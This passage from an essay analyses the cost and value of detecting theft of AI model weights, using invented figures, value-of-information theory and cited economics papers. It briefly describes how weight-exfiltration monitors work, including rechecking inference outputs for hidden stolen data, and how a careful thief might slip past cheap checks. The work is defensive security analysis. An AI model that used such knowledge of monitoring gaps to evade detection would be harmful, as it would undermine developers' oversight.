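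The severity of the promised response should depend on the signal. Baliga and colleagues found that committing to a response in advance always reduces attacks, but that a defender should sometimes retaliate less after an ambiguous signal, because when attacks are rarer, a larger share of signals are false. It makes sense to investigate automatically after each alarm, but not to accuse anyone automatically. If the attacker is a state that fears no penalty, the money is better spent on interrupting the theft or protecting the next model.

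The commitment can deter only thieves who know about it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022) that a defender can sometimes deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate, even if it can't be sure who attacked. The developer can announce that it monitors its weights and how it will respond, while keeping secret which systems it watches and what sets off the alarm.

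Committing to a response does little about managers who would rather not know. To address this, an outside body such as an auditor or a government agency could receive each alarm at the same time as the developer, so that someone would notice if managers left one unexamined. The outside body could also stage mock thefts to check that the alarm sounds and that staff respond.

The outside body would need strong security, because its record of a developer's alarms would help a thief learn what the detector misses. It would also have to forbid its staff from trading on what they learned. And it should have a say in which systems the developer monitors. Otherwise, managers could still avoid bad news by leaving out the most exposed ones.

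## Setting the value of all responses against the cost

A developer that has decided in advance how to respond to an alarm can add up the detector's value for each response and compare the total with the detector's cost. The table does this for four decisions, using the example detector, with a detection rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a prior of 10%. These figures and the sums of money are invented. As before, K is the cost of a response and B is the loss it averts if thieves have the weights.

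| Decision | K | B | Action threshold | When to respond | Detector's yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | $2 million | $200 million | 1% | Every year | 0 |
| Tighten safeguards | $200 million | $1,000 million | 20% | After an alarm | $23 million |
| Reassess rivals | $50 million | $200 million | 25% | After an alarm | $3.75 million |
| Slow development | $5,000 million | $8,000 million | 62.5% | Never | 0 |

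The total is $26.75 million a year, most of it from the emergency programme to tighten safeguards. Notification adds nothing because, as before, the developer reports every year anyway. B for notification is twice the earlier figure because the report now goes to other developers as well as the government. Slowing development adds nothing because one alarm raises the probability only to 47%. The $8,000 million is an average that allows for the chance the thief can't return.

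The developer can add these values only if the decisions are separable, meaning that one response doesn't change what another costs or how much harm it averts. For example, if slowing development also kept the next model away from thieves, tightening safeguards would avert less harm.

A government's gain is also easy to count twice, because a report averts losses only through what its recipients do. In the earlier example, an intelligence agency combined the developer's alarm with its own hints and sometimes disabled the stolen copy. That operation was worth about $1.85 million a year. Anyone who adds it as a fifth decision has to subtract the losses it averts from the $200 million for notification.

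Perfect information would be worth about $397 million a year for the four decisions, and $300 million of that would come from the decision about slowing development. The example detector provides about 7% of the total. Better evidence would therefore be worth most for the decision about slowing development, which a single alarm can't affect.

### A second detector

Suppose the developer adds a second detector with the same error rates, and the two are independent once we know whether a theft happened. If both alarms sound, the probability of theft is about 88%. If only one sounds, it is 36%, and if neither does, it is 4.2%.

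| Decision | One detector | Two detectors | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tighten safeguards | $23 million | $33.65 million | $10.65 million |
| Reassess rivals | $3.75 million | $5.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Slow development | 0 | $36.75 million | $36.75 million |
| Total | $26.75 million | $75.6 million | $48.9 million |

The second detector is worth nearly twice as much as the first because two alarms together justify slowing development. In 1.6% of years, both alarms sound because of a theft, and slowing gains $3,000 million. In another 0.225% of years, both sound by coincidence, and slowing wastes $5,000 million. The average gain is $48 million minus $11.25 million, or $36.75 million a year.

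For tightening safeguards, the second detector adds less than half as much value as the first, because the developer would already respond to a single alarm. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that two sources of information can compete in this way only if one of them can change the decision by itself. If the first source can't do this, it is worth nothing alone, so the second adds the whole value of the pair, which is never less than the second source's value alone.

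A source that can't change a decision by itself may therefore still be worth having. In one of the paper's examples, such a source raises the value of another by 25%, because it makes one of three possibilities less likely and the other source distinguishes well between the remaining two. But two sources that settle the same question can make each other nearly worthless. In another example, the value of the second source falls from 2.5 units to less than 0.1 once the first is known.

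Each detector makes the other more valuable for one decision and less valuable for others. *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2010) strictly defines two signals as complements or substitutes only if the effect is the same in every decision, so these detectors are neither. A security team that judged a second detector only by what it added to the emergency programme would value it at $10.65 million and might turn it down even if it was worth more than it cost across all responses.

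The gains do eventually shrink. A third independent detector would add about $40 million a year, and a fourth about $26 million.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value. If information has any value under those conditions, later amounts must be worth more than the first, at least for a while. This is unlike most goods, where the first unit is usually the most valuable.

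We can see this by starting with a useless detector, whose detection and false-alarm rates are both 5%, and raising only its detection rate. The table shows the total value for the same four decisions at each detection rate.

| Detection rate | Probability of theft after an alarm | Detector's yearly value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 18% | 0 |
| 20% | 31% | $7.75 million |
| 40% | 47% | $26.75 million |
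| 60% | 57% | $45.75 million |
| 80% | 64% | $79.75 million |
| 90% | 67% | $119.25 million |

The detector is worth nothing until its detection rate reaches about 11%, when an alarm first justifies the emergency programme. Between 15% and 75%, each extra percentage point adds $0.95 million to its value. Above 75%, a single alarm justifies slowing development, and each point adds $3.95 million.

According to *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), the nonconcavity means that nobody buys small quantities of information and that demand for it jumps when the price changes. If the developer could buy any detection rate up to 90% at a fixed price for each percentage point above 5%, it should buy nothing at $1.5 million a point but all 85 points at $1.3 million.

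The result depends on two main conditions. The first is that the decision-maker has a clear best action before learning anything, so a slight change in the probability doesn't change the action much. This condition fails if the emergency programme averts $2,000 million, because its action threshold then equals the prior. In that case, even raising the detection rate from 5% to 6% would be worth $1.8 million a year.

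The second condition is that a small amount of information changes beliefs only slightly, which is not true of rare but conclusive evidence. Suppose an informant network learns of only one theft in 100 but is never wrong. It would be worth $3.95 million a year for the four decisions, while a detector that catches 10% of thefts with a 5% false-alarm rate is worth nothing. A developer with a small budget may therefore benefit more from looking for evidence that could prove a theft, even if it will rarely find any.

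*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that depends only on the signal. If it holds, the first small amount of information is worthless to everyone, whatever they are trying to decide.

Critics say that the result depends on how we measure an amount of information, and Radner and Stiglitz accepted that this matters. Chade and Schlee show that relabelling the units doesn't remove the problem if the first unit has a positive cost. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, instead measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful signal of each size. The first small amount then always has some value, and each further unit adds no more than the one before. If the decision-maker gets the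 least useful signal of each size, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

Which view fits weight theft depends on what the developer can buy. A developer who installs traffic monitoring has to accept the error rates the technology allows, so Radner and Stiglitz's result is probably the better guide. Planting secret examples in the training data, so that a copied model could be recognised later, is closer to Whitmeyer's favourable case.

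### When the detectors share their mistakes

The second detector's $48.9 million depends heavily on assuming that the detectors are independent. In the earlier example of overlapping alarms, two alarms put the probability of theft at only 64%, barely enough to justify slowing development. With that overlap, and with each detector having the usual error rates on its own, the pair is worth $36.1 million a year, so the second detector adds $9.3 million.

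Shared false alarms are the main reason two alarms are weak evidence of theft. If the detectors caught thefts independently but still shared innocent causes of alarm, two alarms would mean only a 50% chance of theft. In that case, the developer should not slow down, no matter how often the detectors agreed.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limits on this smaller number tend to be "remarkably low". For example, if sources estimate the same quantity equally well and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.5, no number of them is better than two independent sources. A developer with three monitors on the same network might gain more from adding one that uses different data, such as a search for offers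 to sell the weights, than from adding a fourth network monitor, even if the search has worse error rates.

### What monitoring costs

In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues divide the costs of an intrusion detector into development, operation, response and the damage from attacks. They add a penalty for false alarms that interrupt legitimate work. Their figures are relative scores, not dollars. An attack that gives an intruder full control of a machine scores 100 for damage and 40 to 60 for the response, so a response is worthwhile. A scan that only looks for weaknesses scores 2 for damage and 5 to 7 for the response, so staff should only record it.

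They also found that the most informative measurements can cost the most. Checking the first packet of a connection has a cost score of 1 or 5, while comparing many events over time has a score of 100. A slow theft may show up only when many events are compared. Running the cheap checks first and using the expensive ones only on what remains would save money, though a careful thief could try to pass the cheap checks.

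The best-documented technical cost of detecting weight theft is repeating the model's calculations. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a checker can process a finished reply all at once, whereas the original server had to write it one token at a time. Writing uses the hardware three to five times less efficiently than checking. Suppose a service sends out a terabyte of text a day as 500 million two-kilobyte messages, and 1% of them hide stolen data. Rechecking about 0.02% of the traffic would cover roughly 1,000 of the messages hiding stolen data each day. For a developer that spends a hypothetical $5 billion a year running its models, this would cost about $0.2–0.3 million a year, if most of the original cost came from writing the replies.

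The remaining costs in this table are invented:

| Cost | Basis | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Five people to staff one desk day and night | $2 million |
| Engineers and secure logs | Building and maintaining the system | $3 million |
| Repeated calculations | 0.02% of traffic | $0.3 million |
| Investigating minor alerts | About one a day | $0.5 million |
| Slower research | One minute a day for each of 2,000 researchers | $4.2 million |

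The total is $10 million a year, well below the detector's $26.75 million value. The last row assumes that each researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing. If the security checks took five minutes a day instead of one, the cost in that row would rise to about $21 million and the detector would barely break even. A developer should therefore measure how much the monitoring delays its researchers before negotiating the price of the software.

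The table leaves out the cost of needless emergency programmes after false alarms, because the $26.75 million already allows for it.

Lee and colleagues warn that attempts to put a price on everything usually produce misleading results. Privacy is a good example. The checking system rechecks only a few replies, but it needs a secure record of every prompt and reply because a thief must not be able to predict which ones it will recheck. Those records contain customers' conversations and would themselves be a tempting target. Some customers might accept this for a lower price, but others, such as hospitals, may be legally unable to. The developer may have to treat privacy as a limit on what it can monitor and choose the best detector within that limit.

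### Who should pay

Much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people other than the developer. If the developer bears only 30% of the $1,000 million loss that the emergency programme averts, its own B is $300 million and its action threshold is 67%. An alarm cannot raise the probability of theft that high, so the detector is worthless to the developer for this decision, although it is worth $23 million a year to society.

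The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) makes the general point that such harm to others may lead even rational companies to spend less on security than is best for society.

A government that only paid for the detector would achieve nothing, because the developer would still ignore the alarm. The government also has to change how the developer responds. If it paid 70% of the emergency programme, matching its share of the benefit, the programme would cost the developer $60 million and save it $300 million. The threshold would return to 20%. The detector would then be worth $6.9 million a year to the developer and $16.1 million to everyone else. Since the detector costs $10 million a year, the public would also have to contribute at least $3.1 million a year towards it.

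Too large a subsidy would also make the detector worthless for this decision. If the government paid more than about 90% of the programme's cost, the developer would want to run it every year, with or without an alarm.

The alternative is to make the developer liable for the whole loss. *Optimal security investment* (Romanosky, Sharp and Acquisti, 2014) applies the economics of accident law to the similar question of how companies facing disclosure laws and liability to consumers divide their security spending between before and after a breach. Liability would give the developer the right threshold without costing taxpayers anything. But victims would have to prove that the stolen weights caused their losses, which is hard if nobody can prove the theft. A developer might also avoid monitoring so that no alarm could be used against it in court. A duty to monitor combined with a shared fund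 for emergency responses therefore seems more promising, although an inspector would have to check that the developer's monitoring worked.

### Detection or prevention

Before buying the detector, the developer should consider what else the $10 million could do. Prevention has a large advantage because it avoids the whole loss, while a detector helps only with the part that a response can still avert. The four responses together could avert $9,400 million, so a theft must cause at least that much damage. If the total is $10,000 million, $9,800 million remains after notification, which always averts $200 million. Without the detector, cutting the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $98 million.

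On these invented figures, the detector is worth as much as cutting the chance of theft from 10% to about 9.7%. If spending $10 million on better access controls would cut it further, the developer should buy those first. Prevention has less of an advantage when a theft would do less damage. If the only possible loss were the $1,000 million that the emergency programme can avert, prevention would have to lower the chance of theft by 2.3 percentage points to match the detector's $23 million value.

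Prevention also makes the detector less valuable. If better access controls halved the chance of theft to 5%, the detector would be worth only $7.1 million a year, less than it costs. The developer should therefore recalculate the detector's value after each security improvement. A detector that discourages thieves also prevents theft, which complicates the comparison.

Economists often advise dividing a budget so that the last dollar spent on each option brings the same return. Suppose another $1 million would buy either two more points of detection, worth $1.9 million, or a cut of 0.05 points in the chance of theft, worth nearly $5 million. The developer should choose prevention. But this rule can mislead when returns increase with spending, because a small improvement may look worthless even though a large one would be worth its cost.

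A standing policy shows how. Suppose a lighter version of the emergency programme would cost $30 million every year and avert $500 million after a theft, with or without an alarm. It would gain $20 million a year on average. The full programme could then avert only the other $500 million, still at a cost of $200 million. These are the yearly gains after paying for everything, including $10 million for each detector:

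| Choice | Yearly net gain |
|---|---|
| One detector | $16.75 million |
| Standing policy | $20 million |
| Standing policy and one detector | $16.75 million |
| Standing policy and two independent detectors | $46.3 million |
| Two independent detectors | $55.6 million |

A developer that compared one detector with the standing policy would choose the standing policy, find that adding a detector reduced the net gain, and stop there. It would have to compare whole packages to find that two detectors without the standing policy would gain nearly three times as much. If the two detectors shared their false alarms, as in the earlier example, their net gain would fall to $16.1 million and the standing policy would be the better choice.

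### Which estimates matter most

The next table is again for one detector and the original four decisions. It changes one estimate at a time and holds the others fixed. The last column gives the estimate at which the detector's value falls to its $10 million cost.

| Estimate | Range | Detector's yearly value | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 3% to 13% | 0 to $38.5 million | 5.7% |
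| Detection rate | 20% to 60% | $7.75 million to $45.75 million | 22% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% to 1% | $15.5 million to $110.75 million | 12% |
| Loss averted by tightening safeguards | $500 million to $2,000 million | $6.75 million to $66.75 million | $581 million |
| Loss averted by slowing development | $6,000 million to $12,000 million | $26.75 million to $81.75 million | None |

Whether to buy this detector depends mainly on the prior probability of theft, the detection rate and the loss that the emergency programme averts. All three could plausibly be low enough to make it a bad purchase. The loss averted by slowing development can't change the answer, because the other decisions already justify the cost.

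Improving the detector by cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would add $84 million a year, more than any other change in the table. Most of that gain comes from slowing development, which a single alarm would justify once the rate falls below about 2.7%. This estimate is the least reliable part of the calculation, since it depends on invented sums of several billion dollars and on the company being willing to slow down. For a developer that would never slow down, the row for that response doesn't apply, and the improvement is worth $9 million.

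### When the prior is only a range

The break-even prior of 5.7% falls within the 3% to 13% range from the security workshop poll discussed earlier. The developer could start by judging whether its own risk is above or below 5.7%, which is easier than choosing an exact number. A company with a leading model and weak access controls could reasonably conclude that its risk is above 5.7%.

If the developer can't decide on a prior, it can weight the possibilities. Suppose 3% and 13% seem equally likely. Their average is 8%, and at that prior the detector is worth $18.9 million a year, so the developer should buy it. Averaging the detector's values at 3% and 13% would slightly overstate its worth, at about $19.3 million, because that method assumes the developer will know which prior is correct when the alarm sounds.

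Some people refuse to assign probabilities to the priors in a range like this. They could judge each plan by its worst case, which is how Whitmeyer models a decision-maker with several possible priors. The total loss is always worst when theft is most likely, so a developer using this rule would act as if the prior were 13% and value the detector at $38.5 million. They could instead minimise the greatest possible regret. If the developer buys the detector, responds to its alarms and the prior is really 3%, it will lose about $10.7 million a year compared with not buying. If it doesn't buy and the prior is really 13%, it will miss a gain of $28.5 million, so under this rule it should buy.

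All three rules justify buying a detector that costs $10 million. At $20 million, the average is slightly too low to justify buying it, and the comparison of regrets doesn't justify it either, but the worst-case rule still does. That rule suits someone who is willing to pay extra to limit a disaster. It can also justify almost any expense if somebody adds an alarming number to the top of the range, so the developer should be able to defend both ends of the range.

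Narrowing the range for the prior could also be worth paying for. If an independent test of its defences could show whether the prior was 3% or 13%, the developer would buy the $10 million detector only if it was 13%. Its average net gain would rise from $8.9 million to $14.3 million, so the test would be worth up to $5.4 million for one year's decision.
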